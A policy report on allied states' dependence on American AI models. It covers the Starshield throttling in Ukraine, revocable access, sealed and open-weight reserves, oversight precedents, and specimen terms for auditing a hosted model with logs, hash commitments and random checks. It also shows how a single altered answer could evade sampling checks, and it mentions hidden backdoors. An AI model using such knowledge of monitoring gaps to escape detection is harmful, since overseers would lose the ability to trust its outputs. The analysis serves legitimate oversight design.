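The Starshield speed limit in Ukraine returned in November. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* dates its return to the first week of the month, and Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* to the 10th. In Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, two military sources said that by 27 November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it led to heavy drone losses and cancelled missions. SpaceX denies making any change in November, but drone crews and a Ukrainian military investigation found otherwise.

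It is still disputed who ordered the limits:

- Two American officials and a Western one said the October order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior official denied that the president had made such a request.
- The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave the order himself. UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026) adds that, according to one of them, he spoke to Trump beforehand. Some officials insist that he acted alone.
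- A source in the American government told the Hindustan Times that the decision bypassed the Pentagon, and that service partly returned only after the Pentagon sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance.
- Musk says the American military and ultimately the president decide on Starshield's limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the government "cannot direct a private company".

Musk later said that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) interprets his complaint as being about commercial Starlink, and reports that he still denied responsibility for Starshield. The motive is also uncertain. Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian refineries, but nobody has shown that the limits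 were part of that pressure. *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate and that two senators have demanded the records.

Ukraine noticed the fault within hours because its drones lost contact, but an ally would have no such clear sign that a planning model had become slightly worse. Although the fault was obvious, Ukraine still doesn't know whom to hold responsible, because SpaceX and the American government each say the other is responsible. An ally that rents a model from an American company would also have to deal with both the company and the American government.

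The limit also varied by location. In late November, Starshield worked normally over land that Ukraine held but badly over land it was trying to retake. A supplier could similarly restrict a hosted model by subject, giving full help with cyber defence but poor help with planning an attack that the supplier state opposed.

Short-range drones, which fly on radio links or fibre-optic cables, carried on as before. Interceptor crews went back to older radio equipment, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). Ukraine had reason to prepare for this. Three people told Reuters that Musk had coverage cut around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive (Mint, *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*). At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for a failed encirclement. SpaceX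 calls the report inaccurate. Ukraine kept relying on Starlink for four more years.

### The argument that revocability defeats the proposal

These cases support a general objection to access without weights:

1. A model makes a large difference to a military only if the military reorganises its work around it.
2. The further this goes, the more the military loses when access stops.
3. The supplier state can stop access within hours, and is most likely to do so in a dispute.
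4. The partner must therefore either rely on the model and accept that it can be coerced, or hold back and gain little. A copy of the weights avoids this choice because nobody can take it back.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice as one between dependency and weakness. A government that expects to lose its best cyber defences over a trade dispute may give way before the supplier state even threatens to withdraw access.

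The objection is strongest for work that needs immediate answers, such as guiding a convoy or intercepting a missile. It is much weaker where the results outlast the access. If an ally repaired a flaw that Mythos had found in its power grid, the grid would still be safer after a cut-off. An ally can therefore use a revocable service heavily for finding flaws, testing equipment and writing software, and be more careful about building it into live operations.

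The size of the loss also depends on what the partner can switch to. Suppose the main model does work worth A per day and a reserve does work worth R. The main model is gone for d days, and the partner needs s of those days to get the reserve working. The loss is then

d(A − R) + sR.

The June order lasted eighteen days. If a partner's reserve were, for illustration, 80 per cent as useful as the model it replaced, and switching took three days, the partner would lose the equivalent of six days' work over that period. A partner that had never practised and could not switch in time would lose all eighteen. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude, so a reserve that exists only in a contract or on a hard drive may not help much.

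### Pinned versions and second suppliers

Version pinning protects a partner from changes the company wants to make. The American government wants this protection for itself. In a national security memorandum of 5 June, it told its agencies to ensure that companies need federal approval to disable, degrade or materially modify any AI system the agencies' missions depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the government made Anthropic do this to allies.

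An ally could ask for the same clause, but an order from the American government would override an American company's promise. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to stop its cloud operations in Europe, but a court case could easily last longer than an eighteen-day cut-off. Pinning would restrain the supplier state only if that state also signed the agreement.

A second supplier helps when a problem affects only one company or model. The EU could turn to GPT-5.5-Cyber in June because the order covered only Anthropic. But that same month, OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

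The value of extra suppliers falls quickly if they share a government. Let p be the chance that any one company's service fails in a given year for reasons of its own, and q the chance that the government cuts off all of them. With k suppliers, the chance of losing every service is

q + (1 − q)p^k.

If the suppliers' government has a 5 per cent chance of ending an ally's access, and each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of ending its own service, an ally with one supplier has a 9.8 per cent chance of losing access. A second supplier reduces this to 5.2 per cent, but a third reduces it only to 5.0 per cent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the government. Adding a supplier in another country would reduce that risk, but a model from outside the United States and China would be much less capable.

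### Sealed copies and open-weight reserves

A sealed machine in the partner's data centre keeps working if its connection to the supplier is cut, but an order like the one in June could still stop it. That order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, so it would presumably have applied to a sealed copy in Brussels and required any supplier able to disable the key to do so. The copy is safe from withdrawal only if the key stays in the partner's country under rules the supplier cannot change alone. The partner would still need the supplier for security fixes and newer versions.

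CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from an American defence think tank, recommends confidential computing as a response to foreign fears of data access and "kill switches". This helps with data access but doesn't prevent remote shutdown, because a cloud company that cannot read a customer's queries can still turn off the machine. CNAS also warns that keeping everything in one country makes it fragile. Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, whose rules on keeping data at home had limited the use of backups abroad. An ally with a sealed model should therefore keep a second one elsewhere, perhaps on a neighbour's territory.

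An open-weight model is the only backup that an ally can hold today without anyone's agreement. In July 2026, independent evaluators placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to the risk consultancy AKE in *China* (2026). It ranked behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 falls back on. American companies have since released stronger models, and RUSI notes that closed models still lead in the hardest work on exploiting software flaws.

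K3 needs dozens of accelerators, but an ally could use them for routine work in peacetime. This would spread the cost and give staff practice with the model, so they could switch to it faster in a crisis.

The supply of new open models may shrink. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese plan to release basic models freely, review advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive in China. Washington is also debating limits on open weights. Neither government can recall a file that an ally has already downloaded, so the ally should save and test each strong model when it appears. It also has to read the licences, because some, such as those for Meta's Llama models, prohibit most military uses. Testing matters even more with a Chinese model, though no test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

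### Receiving weights or building a model together

| Option | Capability | Delay behind the leading models | Cost to the partner | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, one or more suppliers | The best the partner's tier allows | Short, while access lasts | Fees and testing | On the companies and their government every day |
| Sealed local copy | High, but the supplier may keep its newest model at home | Probably months | Fees and a data centre | For fixes and new versions, and for keys if the supplier renews them |
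| Open-weight reserve | High, but weaker at the hardest cyber tasks | Roughly three months to a year | A data centre and staff | On foreign governments for future releases |
| Copy of the weights | The best available on the day of delivery | None at first, then growing | A data centre and very strong security | For new versions |
| Pooled development | Unproven | Years until the first model | Tens of billions of dollars, shared | On the other members |

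All five options also depend on foreign chips, at least for now.

A partner that holds a copy of the weights can keep running the model in the first week of a war, whatever the supplier state decides. This advantage shrinks if no new copies follow. Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three to six months, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within six to twelve months. If those models remained free, a model received once would be no better than a free one within a year. To stay ahead, the partner needs regular deliveries, which the supplier state can stop as easily as it can stop a hosted service. Holding weights therefore makes the loss gradual rather than sudden, which is valuable in a short crisis but does not make the partner independent.

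Middle-sized states would not need a supplier state if they built leading models together. Abecassis and colleagues advocate this, calling it the only workable way to combine top capability with sovereignty at a manageable cost. Their comparison table gives such a partnership, which doesn't exist yet, the best rating on all three tests.

Their own figures show how hard it would be. In October 2025, the United States had the computing power of about 1,079,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had that of 79,000. The leading training run in 2028 was projected to cost $6.6 billion, and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. The EU plans to have five large centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Counting each chip as one H100, these centres would have about half the computing power the United States had in 2025, though newer chips are faster.

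One strength of the partnership would be its potential talent pool, since 87 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that data centres in different countries can now work on the same training run, although nobody has yet shown the newest methods at the largest scale. They also argue that members would have a say in how a model is trained, which a state with only access lacks even if that access is never cut off. These are good reasons to start building, but an ally that needs protection in 2027 cannot wait for the result and would have to combine access with a reserve in the meantime.

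### Why a supplier state wants to keep the switch

The supplier state may want to withdraw access for reasons other than coercion. Developers and outside testers often discover a model's dangers only after its release. Anthropic suspects that no company can make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and expects people to find broader methods of doing so in time. If a serious method became public, the supplier would need to stop or repair every copy quickly, including those that allies use. An ally's government may also change, or a spy may steal the ally's login details and query the model for months.

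Chicago Policy Review adds that Washington should offer the most advanced systems only through access it can control and revoke, because a rival could copy or distil them to strengthen itself. The supplier state may also not want its technology used in an attack it opposes. Arms sales normally carry such a condition, although states usually settle it before delivery. Allies also gain from the supplier's ability to withdraw access, because a government that could never correct a mistake would share less, or only older models.

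This argument weakens with each sudden withdrawal, which makes it easier for an allied finance ministry to justify paying for its own data centres. As the Chicago Policy Review article acknowledges, American leverage lasts only while American models are much better than the alternatives and allies find the terms credible. The article therefore proposes keeping revocation as an emergency safeguard rather than a routine means of pressure. Allies would know in advance what determines their tier, when Washington may restrict their access and what protects them from abrupt termination. In return, they would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else can use the model.

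The June order left Anthropic's older models running, which suggests a way to separate the two uses of the switch. An agreement could let the supplier state recall a new model immediately for safety reasons, while guaranteeing the partner the previous version for a fixed period, on sealed machines that the supplier cannot turn off. The supplier state could still act on a newly discovered danger within hours, but it would have much less power to punish an ally, who would lose only the new version's improvements. A government that wants the switch mainly for safety would give up little by accepting this arrangement, so a refusal would be some evidence that it also wants the switch for leverage.

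## Oversight that two states can agree on

A promise to keep an ally's model running, or to leave the ally's queries unread, is worth little if the ally can't check whether it has been kept. Under the sixth premise of the case for access, an overseer whom both sides accept does this checking. States have hardly any experience of overseeing AI together, but they have long sent inspectors into foreign factories, missile bases and ministries.

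Agreed oversight means an arrangement with five elements:

1. **A written mandate** lists the promises that the overseer checks.
2. **An overseer both sides accept** carries out the checks. Either side can object to a particular person, but neither can fill every post alone.
3. **A right to named evidence** entitles the overseer to specific logs, machines, documents and staff by a deadline, so that neither side can choose what to show each time.
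4. **A duty to report** obliges the overseer to tell both sides what it found, and also what it could not establish.
5. **A way to settle disputes** determines who decides when the two sides disagree, and what happens to the service in the meantime.

### Company audits and regulators

When a supplier commissions its own audit, it chooses the auditor, the questions and the findings it publishes. Anthropic, for instance, decided which examples to keep out of the public version of METR's review, and an ally had no right to see them.

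The European Union's AI Act lets regulators examine a general-purpose model without its maker's consent. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

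These powers are of limited use to an ally's armed forces. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It also binds companies, so the Commission could question Anthropic under Article 91 but could not make the White House disclose what it had told Anthropic to do. Agreed oversight lacks the force of a regulator's order, because a state can refuse to sign, but it can cover the supplier state's own conduct.

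### Three precedents

Each of the arrangements in the table has some version of all five elements.

| Element | Huawei equipment in Britain | Tracking of terrorist finance | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Oversight Board's terms of reference | Articles 12 and 13 of a 2010 agreement | Article XI and a protocol on inspections |
| Overseer | A board with a British official in the chair and a Huawei executive as deputy | Independent overseers, one of them an EU appointee whom Washington accepts | Inspectors from the other side, on lists exchanged in advance |
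| Evidence | Source code, equipment and information, by set deadlines | Every search, live or afterwards | Listed sites and missiles, with agreed instruments |
| Reporting | Yearly, to Britain's National Security Adviser | Regular joint reviews, with a report to the European Parliament and Council | A written report after each inspection |
| Disputes | Consensus, or else the chair decides | Consultation; either side may suspend the agreement after a breach | A joint commission |

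### Reading Huawei's code in Banbury

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, in November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government. About forty specialists examined the source code of the equipment Huawei sold to British networks. Huawei owned HCSEC, but the centre's permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

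A parliamentary committee questioned in 2013 whether this was independent enough. After a review, Prime Minister David Cameron's statement *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) announced stronger oversight and a leading role for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in choosing the centre's senior staff. The Oversight Board followed in 2014. Its terms of reference, printed in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, let GCHQ decide if the members disagreed. The board hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters.

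In its *1st Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. In its *Annual Report 2018*, it could give only "limited assurance", partly because Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code in its archives. Huawei sent everything again in 2017, and the new packages all contained more code than the old ones.

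The other reason was harder to fix. The inspectors read Huawei's source code, but the equipment runs a binary, a file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The inspectors could not reproduce the binaries in British networks from the source code they had read, so they could not be sure it was the code the equipment was running. According to the *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's build process relied on outdated tools, some of which gave different results each time, and on machines that still held files from earlier builds. Huawei and the centre eventually produced a reproducible version of one product, but no British operator could install it because it was not compatible with the rest of the network.

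The inspectors also found several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults in 2018 alone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directed the work, blamed poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, and took the findings as a sign that the oversight was working. That is fair, because the board had told ministers plainly what it did not know, and a Huawei executive was among the members who agreed the text. But the board could not make Huawei improve. The *Annual Report 2020* recorded only limited progress, and it took until the end of 2020 for eight product builds to meet the NCSC's standard for matching source code to equipment.

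Smaller problems also showed how a supplier can hinder an inspector without openly refusing anything. In 2020, hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests, a problem auditors had also noted in earlier years. Huawei let the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff lapse in December, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The board concluded that the late deliveries had done no harm that year.

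In May 2020 a third country, the United States, upset the arrangement by restricting Huawei's access to American technology. The NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for some of the company's products. As the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* explains, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered the removal of equipment already installed.

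The board's public reporting stopped soon afterwards. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* cites a Telegraph article saying that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided in 2021 not to publish the annual report. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the responsible department has since ended the board's work and refers to "stronger departmental governance arrangements". The terms of reference let the National Security Adviser decide how to distribute the reports, so they did not oblige the government to keep publishing them.

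The board's reports concern telephone networks, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The most useful one is that inspecting a product achieves little unless the inspector can show that the same product is in use. Showing this should be easier for AI because weights don't have to be compiled, so a hash can tie the inspected file to the one that runs. If the supplier compresses the weights after the inspection, a signed statement can link the two files, as in the Cambridge prototype. The software around the model still needs a reproducible build, which Huawei failed to achieve.

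The centre's main method would not work for AI models, because nobody can read a model's weights for flaws the way a specialist reads source code. Its pace would also be too slow. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, but an AI supplier that released a version every three months would replace its model eight times in that period. Britain also had bargaining power that few allies would have with an American AI company, because Huawei wanted to sell to British networks that could buy elsewhere. Huawei accepted a board on which the customer's intelligence agency had the final say.

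### European overseers in the US Treasury

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began searching records of international bank transfers for terrorists' money. Many of these records belong to SWIFT, a company that carries messages between banks, and some are stored in Europe. The *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) lets the Treasury obtain the records stored in Europe on certain conditions.

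The US Treasury sends SWIFT a request for data, with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. SWIFT then hands over the data. Before searching it, a Treasury analyst has to record a reason to believe that the person is linked to terrorism. Independent overseers can watch each search as it happens, ask for more justification and block it. The European Commission appoints one of them, whom the United States has to accept and clear. The United States gave a foreign official the power to stop its counter-terrorism searches inside the Treasury building because it wanted data held in Europe.

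The overseers have used this power. The European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012) covers twenty months in which analysts made 31,797 searches. The overseers told the reviewers that they had checked all searches of the data supplied under the agreement. Every overseer, including the EU's, had blocked searches while waiting for more information. The EU had only one overseer, so the United States agreed to a deputy, which the agreement did not require.

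The same report gives reasons for caution about the reviews themselves:

- The joint review took three days. The reviewers watched a demonstration of searches but did not check the system against its log files.
- The Treasury would not disclose how much data it received, only that the amount was falling.
- American clearance rules kept some data from the EU's overseer, who relied on colleagues to cover the gap. SWIFT had recruited those colleagues.
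- Europol rejected none of the Treasury's 21 requests for data, though it asked for more information about three. It also benefited from the scheme, since European authorities could ask the Treasury to run searches for them.

By the sixth review, in 2022, the reviewers were also checking a random sample of data requests and searches, and the European Commission was "overall satisfied". The evidence is therefore stronger for the overseers' daily work than for the early reviews, which relied heavily on what the Treasury chose to explain.

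Neither document mentions AI, but a search of bank records closely resembles a supplier opening its log of an ally's queries. In both cases, one side holds the other's sensitive records and has a legitimate reason to look at a few of them. An AI agreement could copy the rule almost word for word, requiring a stated suspicion for each search and an overseer who can stop it. It could also copy a provision that, if one side suspends the agreement, the safeguards still apply to data already handed over.

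There would be too many queries for human overseers to review. The Treasury made about 1,590 searches a month, while NATO's busiest month could contain 30 million requests on the earlier estimate, nearly 19,000 times as many. Machines would have to check the traffic, and people would deal with the exceptions. An overseer's power to block searches protects records from being read, but it cannot make a supplier answer queries, so an ally still needs a reserve for continuity.

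### Counting neutrons through a missile's canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. It could keep the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one warhead and a first stage similar to the SS-20's. Both missiles were kept in closed canisters, and the Soviet Union did not want American inspectors to look inside.

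At former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s, inspectors counted the neutrons coming through the missile canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning how either warhead was built. American inspectors also monitored the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

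The inspections worked for the missiles and sites they covered, but they ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's joint commission could not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. By then it had no inspectors in Russia under the treaty who could have examined the missile.

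Model weights give off no such signal, but a cryptographic commitment can partly replace it. Like the neutron count, a hash of the weights confirms one fact about a secret object and reveals almost nothing else. But inspectors can bring their own neutron detector, while the supplier's computer produces the hash. They have to trust that computer or demand a proof that the committed weights produced the model's answer.

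The neutron count also had a simple purpose, which was to show which of two kinds of missile the canister held. Checking that a model is the one both states agreed on is similarly simple, but no single measurement can establish whether the model would ever favour its maker's government.

Later work on warheads came closer to what an AI inspector would need. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed detectors with an "information barrier". The detector analysed a warhead's radiation in detail but showed the inspectors only a red or green light. It never went into routine use. The warhead's owner feared that such a device would leak secrets, and the inspector feared that it would show green for a fake. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

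An ally could do the same with the sealed machines that test a supplier's model and release only a score, much as Petrie and colleagues propose for their enclosures. The method doesn't protect against a flaw that both sides' experts overlook, or one the chip maker has hidden in every copy.

### An inspector who lost access

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest thing to an allied inspector of American AI models. It tests them before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026 it learned how much those agreements depended on the US government.

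Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

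Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

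According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not give a full list, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal himself. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

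The American request had a reasonable purpose. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in government networks, and a government may want to fix its own networks first. The White House asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a pre-release test is no longer useful once the model is released, so a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect as a refusal.

A White House request was enough to keep the institute, the best-funded government body of its kind and part of one of America's closest allies, away from new models. The White House issued no public order, and it broke no agreement because the institute's agreements were with the companies. The institute regained access through a minister's persuasion rather than through any right.

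The EU's overseer in Washington is in a stronger position because the United States signed the 2010 agreement. The United States could still end the arrangement, but it would have to give notice through diplomatic channels, and the EU could respond by stopping the data transfers. An AI agreement therefore needs the supplier state's signature as well as the company's. It should also make the loss of an inspector's access a reportable event, since an ally might otherwise take the inspector's silence for approval.

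### Specimen terms for an AI access agreement

The terms below apply to a model that the supplier hosts. They combine the precedents with the technical checks described earlier, and the numbers are illustrative starting points for negotiation.

1. **Signatories and overseers.** The supplier, the supplier state and the partner all sign. Each government names two overseers, and the four choose a chair. All five obtain both governments' security clearances before the service starts.
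2. **What the log contains.** For each request, the log records the time, the query, the answer, the cause of any refusal, and fingerprints of the weights, hidden instructions and filters. The partner stores it for a year under a lock with three keys, one each for the partner, the supplier and the overseers. The supplier keeps a daily hash of the log.
3. **Who may open it.** Any two of the three keys open an entry. A side that wants to read one names the suspected breach and the fewest entries that could settle it. The overseers decide within 48 hours and record every opening. They read entries about current military operations only on the partner's premises.
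4. **Changes to the model.** The supplier gives 45 days' notice of any change to the weights, hidden instructions or filters, and keeps the old version available for 90 days after the change. It may make an urgent security fix at once if it tells the partner within 24 hours and explains the reason within seven days.
5. **Random checks.** Each month the overseers pick 300 past requests at random. The partner may add up to 200 a day of its own choice. The supplier proves within seven days which model produced each answer.
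6. **Incidents.** Each side tells the other and the overseers within 24 hours if it discovers stolen weights or login details, unauthorised reading of the log, a wrong model in service, or serious harm from an answer. A full account follows within 30 days. The supplier state reports in the same way any order it gives that restricts or alters the service.
7. **Loss of access.** If the overseers cannot examine a version for seven days, they report that they can give no assurance about it. The partner may then stay on the previous version until they can.
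8. **Reports.** The overseers publish a yearly grade of full, limited or no assurance, with reasons. Each government has 30 days to remove secrets from the text but cannot change the grade or stop publication.
9. **Disputes.** The overseers establish the facts within 14 days, by majority vote if necessary. The governments then have 30 days to agree on a remedy. The version in service and the overseers' access stay as they are during this time, except for urgent security fixes.

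The 45-day deadline leaves time for six weeks of tests on a new version. The 300 random checks are meant to expose frequent tampering, and the checks the partner chooses guard against tampering with a single important answer. The overseers' workload looks manageable if machines do the checking and people examine only the failures. At the Treasury, about half a dozen overseers, some part-time, handled some 75 searches per working day.

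Clearances could delay the start. New staff at the Huawei centre typically waited six months for theirs, and the EU's overseer worked for more than a year without seeing everything. Choosing the chair is another likely obstacle, because the chair has the deciding vote when the two governments' overseers disagree. A retired judge or senior engineer from a third allied country might be acceptable to both, but that country may depend on the same supplier state for access.

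The supplier state will probably object most to reporting its own orders, because some will be secret, and an order to degrade an ally's service would be among the most secret. As a compromise, it could report secret orders only to the overseers, who would lower the published grade without giving the reason. The partner would then know to move important work to its reserve, even without knowing what had changed.

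## Making the terms enforceable

An overseer's finding that a supplier served the wrong model achieves little unless somebody can act on it. The sixth premise of the case for access requires consequences as well as detection. The table lists the main ways each party could break the terms and who could respond.

| Breach | How it comes to light | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier substitutes or degrades the model | Proofs against the published commitment; timing, if the service is only slower | Refund, fixed damages, return to the promised version | Partner, by withholding payment; arbitrators |
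| Supplier state orders a cut-off | The service stops | Switch to a reserve; suspend something the supplier state wants | Partner's government |
| Supplier state reads queries | The record of log openings; copying live queries may leave no trace | Move secret work elsewhere; compensation from the supplier | Partner; courts |
| Supplier state has an answer altered | A proof of that answer, if the partner demands one | Diplomatic and economic retaliation | Partner's government and its allies |
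| Partner misuses the model | Automated alerts; log entries that the overseers open | Warning, narrower access, suspension | Supplier, after the overseers' finding |
| Partner copies the model | Unusual volume or pattern of queries | Cap on queries, suspension, damages | Supplier; arbitrators |
| Partner passes on access | Connections from unapproved addresses | Cancelled logins, suspension | Supplier |

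The supplier can apply most of its remedies itself within minutes. The partner can withhold payment and switch to a reserve, but for anything more it needs arbitrators, courts or its own foreign ministry.

### When cheating pays

A party that weighs costs against benefits will keep to the terms if cheating would lose it more, on average, than it gains. Let p be the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating. The condition for deterrence is

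p × F > G.

Suppose a partner pays $200 million a year for a service that costs the supplier $100 million in computing. The supplier secretly answers 10 per cent of requests with a compressed model that needs half the computing, which saves it $5 million a year. The overseers check 300 random requests a month, as in the specimen terms. When a checked request was answered by the compressed model, they have only a 1 per cent chance of detecting it. By the sampling formula, they still have a 97 per cent chance of catching the supplier at least once in a year. A penalty of $20 million, a tenth of the annual fee, would then cost a cheating supplier about $19 million on average, nearly four times what it saves.

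One failed check should lead to an investigation, not an automatic fine. In tests by Guo and colleagues, an honest supplier failed fewer than one check in 100,000. With 3,600 checks a year, an honest supplier could still have up to a 3.5 per cent chance of being falsely accused each year.

Now suppose the supplier state wants an ally's operation to fail and values that result at $1 billion. It has the supplier alter one answer out of 30 million that month. The random checks have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including that answer, so to deter this the penalty would have to exceed $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output.

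The partner can do much better by demanding a proof of every important answer. But it also has to show who ordered the alteration and be willing to punish them. If it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the alteration, a 50 per cent chance of proving who ordered it and a 40 per cent chance of acting on that proof, then the chance of punishment, p, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. The penalty must then exceed $10 billion, fifty times the partner's annual fee.

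Proving responsibility and acting on it are both hard in wartime. Ukraine still doesn't know whom to hold responsible for the Starshield speed limit. The supplier state also knows that a country at war may depend on it for ammunition and intelligence, and so would hesitate to retaliate during the fighting.

The partner may have more success reducing the gain from altering answers. If its staff check important answers themselves or against a second supplier's model, one altered answer is less likely to decide the outcome. A sealed machine would also rule out last-minute alterations.

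### Contracts and staged payments

Ordinary commercial cheating is the easiest breach to deal with. The contract can send disputes to arbitration, where a private tribunal chosen by both sides decides the case instead of either country's courts. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce the tribunal's award. A case can easily take a year, so arbitration is better at compensating a partner than at restoring its service.

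If the contract set a fixed sum that the supplier owed for each type of breach, the partner would not have to prove what a slightly worse answer cost it. The sum can't be too large, because some courts, including England's, refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The contract should also guarantee a minimum number of tokens per hour. Otherwise a supplier that slows the service can blame a shortage of computing capacity. Leicht compares this excuse to those of oil exporters.

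Staged payments work faster than arbitration. The partner could pay monthly and place a fifth of each instalment with a neutral bank, which would release the money to the supplier once the overseers gave full assurance for the year. On a $200 million contract, the supplier would have $40 million at stake, eight times what it would gain by cheating in the example. The partner couldn't keep the money by inventing a complaint, because the bank would follow the overseers' grade.

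Neither method puts much pressure on the supplier state, and commercial contracts normally excuse a company that stops service because the law requires it. Legion, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 under the June 2026 directive. It sued the American government, not Anthropic, even though it claimed a "contractual right and license" to the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the directive and called the harm to its business "existential".

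### Promises to fight an order in court

A supplier can also promise to go to court itself if a government orders it to cut off service. In April 2025, Microsoft announced that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure". It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. According to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), the promise to go to court is now legally binding in Microsoft's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

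An AI supplier could sign a similar clause, but a court might not act in time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with controls, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and lifted them after eighteen days. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February, and a judge didn't rule until late August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to Fortune (2026). She had already temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), so a supplier doesn't always have to wait for a final ruling.

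Export controls are also harder to challenge than most government decisions. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (Justia, 2024) exempts them, with narrow exceptions, from the provisions under which American courts usually review agency actions. A challenger can still argue that the government went beyond the statute, as Legion did.

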